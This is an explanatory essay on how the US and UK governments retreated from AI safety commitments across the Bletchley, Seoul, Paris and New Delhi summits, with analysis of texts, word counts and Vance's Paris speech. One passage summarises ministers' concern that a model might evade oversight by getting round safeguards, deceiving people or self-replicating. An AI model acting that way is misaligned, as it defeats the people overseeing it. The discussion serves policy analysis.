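# How governments stepped back from AI safety declarations after the 2023 Bletchley summit

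## What governments endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence, at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, did not endorse the Paris text, and endorsed a less substantial one in New Delhi. How far the two governments retreated depends on what they had agreed to at the start.

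Rishi Sunak's Conservative government convened the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the results of both for the United States. Neither government was still in power when delegations met in Paris, because Labour had won the British election in July 2024 and Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January 2025.

### Texts without legal force

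The summit texts are nonbinding declarations, which governments endorse publicly without taking on legal duties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) contrasts such agreements with treaties. A state that breaks a treaty bears responsibility under international law and may face countermeasures or claims for reparations from the other side, neither of which follows from ignoring a nonbinding agreement. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is moving towards much the same definition. In May 2026 its drafting committee defined a nonbinding agreement as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law, according to *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), a report to the Commission. The committee also called those who join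 such agreements "participants" rather than "parties", the term used for treaties.

The governments did not state in any of their Bletchley or Seoul texts that the text was nonbinding. This omission is common, and lawyers then have to infer the governments' intent from the wording and circumstances. Bradley and colleagues quote the US State Department's advice that its negotiators avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in documents they do not want to be binding. None of those words appears in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK Government. The governments "affirm", "welcome" and "encourage", and the firmest verb they use is "resolve".

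The executive can endorse a nonbinding text of this kind on its own. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but a nonbinding agreement needs no consent from outside the executive branch, which claims the power to make one on practically any topic. Since September 2023, the executive branch has had to report the more significant nonbinding agreements to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve them. In Britain, ministers reported the results of Bletchley to both Houses in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a week after the summit closed.

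If an executive can make an agreement alone, a later executive can withdraw from it alone. Bradley and colleagues describe a nonbinding agreement as a statement of foreign policy "that any party can opt out of unilaterally". In 1917 the American Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, reached an understanding with Japan over China. He later told the Senate that it was a declaration of policy that held only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy". Such agreements can still last. William Howard Taft, as Secretary of War, made an arrangement about the cities at either end of the Panama Canal that he called "revocable at will", and it outlived the administration that made it because later ones went on observing it. Habit and concern for reputation can lead governments to keep some agreements that don't legally bind them. Nonbinding agreements can also become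 the basis for law, as when national regulators built binding rules on the Basel Accords on banking.

The Bletchley Declaration has no withdrawal clause or expiry date, and it designates nobody to receive a notice of withdrawal. It does not even have signatures, only a list under the words "The countries represented were", although news reports and ministers usually call an endorsement "signing". A government that has lost interest therefore has no reason to withdraw formally. Its retreat shows almost only in its later conduct, such as declining to endorse the next text, avoiding a phrase it used to repeat, or giving its officials other work.

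The official page records one addition, New Zealand on 23 October 2024, and no removals. The British government last updated the page on 13 February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, and in June 2026 it still listed both the United States and the United Kingdom. This is weak evidence that no country has formally withdrawn, since governments have no duty to announce a withdrawal and the host has no duty to record one. On paper, however, both countries' positions have not changed since 2023.

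### The Bletchley Declaration

Much of the declaration covers subjects other than catastrophic risk. It opens with what AI could do for health, education and the climate, and its third paragraph lists familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and fairness. Ministers told the UK Parliament that participants at the summit "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and the declaration does not settle the question. Later governments that preferred to talk about growth or inclusion could quote parts of it in support.

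In the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. The definition sets no threshold for size or computing power, and its comparison with "today's" models is slightly ambiguous. Taken literally, "today" means November 2023, and a great many models have passed that level since. The companies that made commitments in Seoul six months later removed the ambiguity by dropping the word "today's", so their definition refers to whichever models are most advanced at the time.

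The governments then distinguished the danger of intentional misuse, where a person uses a capable model to do harm, from that of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. The worry is that a system might do something else and that its makers cannot readily correct it. Both dangers arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Cybersecurity and biotechnology concerned the governments most, and they also mentioned disinformation.

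The declaration's best-known sentence comes next: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", stemming from the models' most significant capabilities. "Deliberate" corresponds to misuse and "unintentional" to the problem of control. Getting China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia to sign that statement was a real diplomatic achievement, but it doesn't commit them to anything. Because it only asserts that harm is possible, a government can stop repeating it but cannot breach it. The declaration doesn't estimate how likely the harm is or how soon it might come, and it never uses the word "extinction".

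The plan had two parts. First, the governments would identify the risks they shared, build a scientific understanding of them based on evidence, and keep that understanding current as capabilities grew. Second, each country would develop its own policies, with more transparency from developers, measures for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise. The governments also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

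Every part of the declaration that might have constrained a government is qualified. "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice. In the resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, the qualifier applies only to "act", so governments would study the risks in any event but act on them only if they saw fit. They would also collaborate on policy "as appropriate", while recognising that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It is hard to imagine both Washington and Beijing endorsing a text without such qualifiers, given how differently they regulate.

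The declaration's omissions matter more than its hedged wording. No government promised to pass a law, license developers, require a test before a model's release or stop a model that failed one. The text sets no danger threshold, budget or reporting duty, and the only future date it mentions is the year of the next meeting. A country could have done very little after the summit ended on 2 November 2023 without clearly breaching the declaration. The governments did affirm that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they encouraged everyone concerned to be open about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

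### Why governments founded safety institutes

The more concrete results of the summit lay outside the declaration. Countries and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for testing frontier models before and after release, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead an international report on the state of the science. Both projects depended on people in government who could judge an AI model, and ministries had few of them. This is the main reason for the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. British ministers told the UK Parliament that states should be able to "directly scrutinise from a technical standpoint", so that they could check a developer's account of its own model. The United Kingdom launched its institute (AISI) around the summit and called it the world's first. The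 United States also announced its own there, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS. By May 2024, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had also set up state-backed bodies for frontier safety, junior technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons in a debate recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The institutes had a weak point from the beginning, because the testing agreement was voluntary and access to unreleased models depended on the companies. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give AISI that access, a finding that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) put to the British government. Bhatti could tell the Commons a month later that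 AISI had carried out its first tests of advanced systems before deployment. He did not answer when the opposition asked whether the companies from Bletchley had all shared their models as promised. (Both the British and the American institute took new names in 2025.)

### The Seoul texts

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced two texts for governments and one for companies. A different group of participants endorsed each text, and China's position differed across the three.

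| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not among them |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the talks, did not endorse |

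The Seoul Declaration was adopted by the leaders of a small, friendly group: the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", giving all three equal rank (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the same governments expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The practical steps for their institutes "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together.

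The Ministerial Statement of the following day had far more governments behind it and was more specific about danger than anything from Bletchley. It discusses risk thresholds, the points at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless somebody took measures to reduce it. Ministers described two capabilities that could take a model to such a threshold. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without anyone's approval. The Bletchley text had an abstract phrase about control, but ministers now listed behaviours that a laboratory could try to test for.

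Ministers were much less specific about what they would do. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government described this as a firmer commitment than it was. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the statement as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, and Bhatti told the UK Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds". When Labour's Chris Bryant asked what legal force the thresholds would have in Britain, Bhatti replied that "these are voluntary agreements" and that the government would legislate "when the time is right".

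The strongest language in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, initially agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each committed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, how it would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Governments made no comparable promise to each other. The companies also used "undertake", one of the verbs the State Department warns its negotiators against.

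However, each company sets its own threshold. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and it may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Bryant asked whether the developers were "still marking their own homework", and under this text they largely were. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold, whereas the Bletchley Declaration gave them nothing comparable to hold governments to. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the UK Government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

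The Chinese state endorsed none of the Seoul texts. CSIS notes that the organisers had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, so it could not join the leaders' declaration. China attended the ministers' day, and the UK Government emphasised its presence, but it is not on the official list of signatories. The Independent and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported at the time that China had not signed. In the Commons, Bryant asked Bhatti to clarify whether it had, but got no answer. When a Conservative MP raised Zhipu.ai, which he linked to Tsinghua University, Bhatti said that it was important for China "to be in the room". A commitment by a company such as Zhipu.ai, however, does not amount to an endorsement by the Chinese state.

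The group that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration had begun to lose members while Sunak and Biden were both still in office. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed it and are likewise missing from the Ministerial Statement, where Mexico and New Zealand appear for the first time. A single absence is weak evidence of withdrawal, since a minister may simply not have travelled, and a government that skips one text has not renounced another. An absence means more when the government explains it or when its other conduct also suggests withdrawal.

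In Britain, the pressure in May 2024 was for stronger AI regulation. Bryant complained to the UK Parliament during the general election campaign that the Conservatives had settled for voluntary promises, when even the United States had gone further through an executive order from Biden. He promised that Labour, if elected, would put legal duties on the leading frontier developers. They would have to give notice before they trained a model above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests and keep their information secure. Less than nine months later, the Labour government declined to endorse the Paris text.

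## How the summits moved from safety to action and impact

France organised the February 2025 summit in Paris around investment, energy, jobs and access to AI, and gave safety only a small place. The text that the British and American governments declined to endorse there was therefore not a sequel to the Bletchley Declaration. The retreat from safety declarations began with the agenda, before any government had to decide whether to endorse the text. Neither the British nor the American government chose that agenda, and the focus of the summits had started to change while Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak were still in office.

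### What a host decides

None of the summit texts sets up a secretariat or a standing agenda for the series. Each host names its own summit, draws up the guest list, divides the work into themes and organises the drafting.

The summits' name changed first. Britain convened Bletchley to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments there referred to "future international AI Safety Summits" in their declaration, but no later host has used that name. South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit. President Yoon Suk-yeol opened it by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as shared values, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), and the leaders included all three in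 their declaration.

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) ends with the leaders looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. Biden's and Sunak's governments both endorsed the declaration, so the new name did not come from their successors. In May 2024, before France gave the word a different meaning, "action" could still have meant acting on safety. Ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the French summit, and they also expected the final version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report before it.

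Attendance grew sharply. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India admitted 300,000 people in February 2026, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the result as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". A senior Indian official, S. Krishnan, said the openness was deliberate, so that more people could hear leading thinkers on AI. The three figures show what each host thought a summit was for, though they aren't quite comparable, since the Indian crowd included thousands of young engineers who had no part in any negotiation.

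A long guest list also makes a strong text harder to write. CSIS thinks the number of participants in Paris made consensus much more difficult. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025), in *Devoid of any meaning*, that when this many countries draft together, they often end up with the smallest common denominator. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 28 countries at Bletchley, as far apart as China and the United States, had accepted the word "catastrophic", and 27 countries in Seoul had accepted a list of dangerous capabilities.

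France's choice of themes probably mattered more. The law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* lists five: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole purpose of the Bletchley summit, was now part of "trust in AI", a theme that aimed to build trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security. India later had seven themes, which it called "chakras", and the closest to safety was "Secure and Trusted AI", according to the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

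The organisers had all but finished the Paris text before the leaders arrived. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, obtained a draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened, and printed it in full in *Leaked*. It matches the final version almost word for word. A version of 7 February, which EU delegations received as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final one mainly in a single sentence, where participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by co-chairs Singh and Verdier, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months to work on this mapping. In the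 final text, as in the January draft, governments only take note of discussions in other forums.

Even as host, France had to bargain over the text. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that France was scaling back its ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, The Times reported that the United States had demanded a text that left out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. If so, France gave way on at most one of these points, because the final text includes both the UN and the environment. It leaves out existential risk, but the French organisers may well have done that anyway. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran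 the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

### What France wanted

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Attracting investment was not among them, but it produced the summit's most quoted number. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly for new data centres, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*. CSIS describes the money as commitments that France had secured for the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion plan for the whole EU, of which private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

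Electricity linked France's commercial aims to its environmental ones. France gets much of its power from nuclear plants, and Macron offered this power to companies looking for data centre sites. Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill", and Macron answered with "plug, baby, plug". France also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use.

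France's other aims were about who benefits from AI. Its organisers wanted a platform to pay for public-interest AI, meaning open data, tools and training that commercial developers may not provide. They also wanted governments to study how AI affects jobs, and they wanted the Global South involved. India co-chaired the summit. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* compares the staging to the UN's climate conferences and describes Macron's aim as a third way in AI governance, beyond American or Chinese leadership. France was courting investors and developing countries at the same event, which gave it a reason not to lead with catastrophic harm.

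### The Paris Statement

The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. Other counts vary slightly. For example, Climate Action lists 61 countries and the same two bodies. The endorsers included China, India, Japan and all 27 EU member states.

The governments set out six priorities. They wanted to:

- reduce digital divides by making AI more accessible;
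- ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encourage uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets;
- make AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- coordinate international governance.

To deliver on these, they pointed to three results. First, some of them had founded the public-interest platform, with an "incubator" attached. Second, they had discussed AI and energy, which they said was a first for a summit, and welcomed the Energy Agency's observatory. Third, they recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and employment. Only the platform involves much action beyond discussion and measurement. On governance, they reaffirmed two UN plans, for a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. A footnote in the Digital Watch Observatory's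 *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI.

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. The governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In the statement's only sentence beginning with "We will", they promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Information integrity is roughly the reliability of what people read and hear, and AI threatens it mainly through disinformation. Disinformation had come after cybersecurity and biotechnology at Bletchley, but it was the only risk the governments named in Paris.

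The Paris Statement praises the earlier summits but keeps very little of what governments had agreed there. It does not mention catastrophic harm, deliberate misuse, biological weapons or systems that escape human control. It also omits, without explanation, the AI safety institutes and the thresholds that ministers had planned to work on. It does not mention Bengio's final report either, which had come out a week or so earlier. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* concludes that the text had "no substantial commitments to AI safety".

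What governments left out of the Paris statement is much better evidence of a change than two word choices that some critics have read too much into. In an essay republished by eTrade for all and summarised in CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*, digital diplomacy specialist Jovan Kurbalija points out that governments merely "noted" the safety commitments, which in diplomatic language falls far short of endorsing them. That is true, but leaders had used the same verb in Seoul, when they first took "note" of the companies' commitments. Kurbalija also sees lower ambition in the choice of "statement" over "declaration", but the French presidency called its own version a *déclaration*, as the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) shows.

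### Counting the words

Word counts give a rough measure of the change. The table below covers the two declarations published by the UK Government, the ministerial text published by the Australian Government, and the Canadian and Indian copies of the later texts. The counts exclude titles, headings, footnotes, annexes and lists of endorsers. They include "safe" and "safety" as whole words, even in names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not "safeguard". The count for "risk" includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based".

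| Text | Length in words (approximate) | "safe" or "safety" | "risk" | "frontier" | "voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 1,135 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 680 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 1,750 | 24 | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Paris Statement (2025) | 800 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

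The overall decline is clear, but it was not steady. The leaders in Seoul used "safe" and "safety" about 18 times per thousand words, up from about 13 at Bletchley, but used "risk" only about 6 times per thousand, down from about 16. They still endorsed safety as a goal, alongside innovation and inclusivity, but said less about what AI might do wrong. A day later, their ministers used "risk" 22 times in a separate text. Comparing Bletchley with only one of the Seoul texts could therefore suggest either that the retreat had begun by May 2024 or that it had not.

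The count treats every use of a word alike, though many uses have little to do with dangerous AI. One of the 24 in the Ministerial Statement is about "social safety nets", and four of the 12 in the Seoul Declaration are in the names of other documents or meetings. In the Paris Statement, two of the six are in strings of adjectives, one is in a list of topics, one is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and two are in praise for earlier summits. None of the six is part of a plan to do anything. CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris, which is a slight overstatement because the word still appeared, though with little substance. The word no longer appeared in New Delhi.

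Counting words can show that "risk" has gone, but not whether the idea survives in other wording. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The second phrase looks like a weaker version of the first, with "security aspects" in place of "risks" and much less urgency, though the resemblance could be an accident.

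The New Delhi Declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, at least once under each of India's seven themes and nearly always to describe a charter, platform or set of principles. The Bletchley Declaration didn't use the word, but that didn't make it any more binding. The repetition suggests only that somebody in New Delhi wanted the point spelled out. Some language on subjects other than safety also disappeared. "Sustainable" appears six times in the Paris Statement but never in the New Delhi Declaration. These counts can't show who removed a word or why, or whether governments tested fewer models after they stopped writing about testing.

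### A welcome change or a missed opportunity

Many people thought the Bletchley agenda had been too narrow and welcomed the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the new text a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and above all the future of work. Kurbalija called it a "leap forward" from speculative dangers to existing problems, and particularly liked its call to avoid market concentration. According to Brookings, the new agenda appeals outside the rich countries because much of the world wants to use AI and fears being shut out by high costs, regulation or systems made for others. A country with no frontier developer can do very little under a declaration about testing frontier models. This may be partly why so many more governments endorsed the later texts, with 90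 countries on the New Delhi list.

Some supporters of a wider agenda were unhappy with how the Paris summit handled it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He wanted more on fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power. Galissaire doubted that the governments agreed on what "sustainable" or "inclusive" meant, and she thought the words were meaningless without that agreement. She did look forward to the energy observatory, as did Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation. He told Transformer that it was an "important step forward" but that governments needed to do more against systemic risks.

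People who worked on frontier safety were more disappointed, partly because they had expected a great deal. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that AI summits every six to twelve months would coordinate an emerging system of tests and reporting. Five months later Herbie Bradley, formerly of AISI, found nothing concrete in the leaked Paris draft about technical research or government testing of AI systems. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the final wording "a step backwards" and believed its weakness had led countries not to endorse it. According to CSIS, his institute had urged countries not to endorse it.

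On 6 February, days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2025) thanked Macron and Bouverot for putting a clear emphasis on "action". The institute took the word to mean building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits, much as ministers had in 2024.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states in AI, governments to confront misuse and loss of control, and more preparation for the economic upheaval he expected. Of these three complaints, only the second was about safety in the Bletchley sense. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' voluntary safety plans and to help measure the dangers. Amodei has an interest in these rules because Anthropic makes frontier models and published the first such safety plan, though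 the rules would apply to Anthropic too.

The Oxford academics also used the phrase "missed opportunity" in their subtitle, but they regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. They did not want to return to the Bletchley agenda. Headlines about a failed summit therefore covered two largely different complaints.

Governments could have pursued both agendas. The Ministerial Statement from Seoul covers severe risks as well as AI's energy use, retraining for workers and help for developing countries. Ministers, including France's, endorsed it nine months before Paris. The people who welcomed the Paris Statement are right that work, access and energy deserve a summit's attention, but the text was only 800 words long and could have covered these subjects without dropping everything else.

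Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, worried instead that too little had changed. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said the progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact" was "clearly a positive development". But he was not convinced that the new names were "much more than cosmetic", because too many international forums kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". His example was the UN's Global Dialogue, which is not one of the AI summits. His remark is wrong about the summit texts, since the declaration that his own government endorsed that week contains neither "safety" nor "risk".

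Safety was still discussed at the Paris and New Delhi summits. In New Delhi, Bengio presented a new edition of his safety report, and Brookings lists several organisations that held discussions on safety and testing. In Paris, side events dealt with loss of human control while the leaders talked about growth. CSIS judged that Vice President JD Vance agreed with Macron's decision to play down risks in favour of opportunity and investment. The United States nevertheless declined to endorse the Paris Statement, so it must have objected to something else in the text.

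## Why the United States did not sign in Paris

Donald Trump had been president for three weeks when the Paris summit ended without an American endorsement. By then he had revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI and set a new goal, but his advisers had not yet written the plan for reaching it. The administration's reasons for refusing to sign are less certain than news reports made them seem. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, asked why Washington had declined and answered with quotations from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, but Vance did not mention the Paris Statement in that speech.

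### From Biden's order to Trump's

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, two days before governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, it was item (ggg) in a section of his Order 14148, so he probably revoked dozens of measures together.

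Some accounts attribute the revocation of Biden's order to Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump signed that December, does the same. But Order 14179, which announced Trump's new policy and was printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Biden's order as "revoked".

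Trump's order set out the new policy in a single sentence, under which the United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". There is nothing in the order about the dangers of AI, allies, summits or international bodies, and the word "safe" appears only where the order cites the title of Biden's earlier one.

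Trump told his officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal, as far as the law allowed. He also gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days, until late July, to write an AI action plan.

The Paris summit closed on day 19 of those 180 days. Brundage noted in *Emergency blog post* that the White House was still asking the public for ideas for the plan. The delegation therefore arrived with a goal but no detailed policy, and had to respond to a text that France had nearly finished by 30 January, ten days after the inauguration. A new government might refuse such a text simply because it had little part in writing it, but that can't be the whole reason if The Times was right that the Americans had demanded particular changes.

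### Who went to Paris

Vance led the delegation. Four days before his speech, three anonymous sources told Reuters that the delegation would include no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute (*Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). Two of the sources were close to Washington's plans, and the third had been briefed. The administration had cancelled plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend, including staff from the institute, which was part of Commerce.

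The administration confirmed only who was going. A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said the delegation included Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI. Neither the institute nor either department immediately commented. The Reuters report is credible because three sources agree, but they are anonymous and it is still only one news agency's account.

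It is also easy to read too much into it. The White House dropped officials from two whole departments, so it may have wanted a small delegation under its own control and not have been thinking about safety in particular. And France had already left the safety institutes out of the text, which gave their staff little to negotiate. Still, if the report is right, the Americans went to Paris without the officials whose job was to test frontier models. (The institute lost the word "safety" from its name later that year.)

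### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February, in his first speech abroad as vice president. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but "to talk about AI opportunity". Conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse", he told the other leaders, and AI called for the opposite. He then made four points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be the partner that other countries choose.
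- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers and make them more productive, not replace them.

Vance objected to regulation mostly because of the burden on companies, and his examples were European. He said the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, left small firms facing endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users. He credited the United States' lead in AI to its light rules, and expected the country to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028. He also cited reports that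 some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept that".

Vance then said that the people asking for rules often already dominate the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. His concern was regulatory capture, economists' term for an industry shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Vance also tied this concern to free speech, saying that a few very large companies might use AI to control what people think. He gave the example of image generators that had shown George Washington as black.

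Late in the speech, Vance warned that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He said a country that bought their cheap, subsidised technology was "chaining" itself to "an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but he mentioned security cameras and 5G equipment, and Hallam took him to mean Beijing. The timing supports this reading. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model the month before, and shares in the American chip maker Nvidia had fallen by about 17 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* describes how DeepSeek's success turned attention at the summit towards geopolitical competition.

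Vance's most quoted line was that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building power stations and chip factories. But near the end of his speech he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", only that "focus matters". He had also promised to keep adversaries from AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people", thereby conceding that some are dangerous. He compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones.

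Governments at Bletchley had worried both about people misusing AI and about AI systems escaping human control. Vance accepted a version of the first worry, focused on foreign adversaries, but did not discuss the second. His comparison of AI to a sabre fits the second worry poorly, because a sabre does nothing unless someone picks it up.

### The administration's case and the replies to it

The argument against early regulation goes beyond the line about hand-wringing. Every rule has drawbacks, even one that prevents some harm, and some of them are hard to see because nobody misses a medicine or a company that never existed. Compliance also costs small firms proportionally more than large ones, so rules aimed at large firms can protect them from smaller competitors. And if democracies slow down while authoritarian states do not, the authoritarian states may end up with the most capable systems.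 Someone who accepts these points can take AI's dangers seriously and still think that early regulation would make the world less safe.

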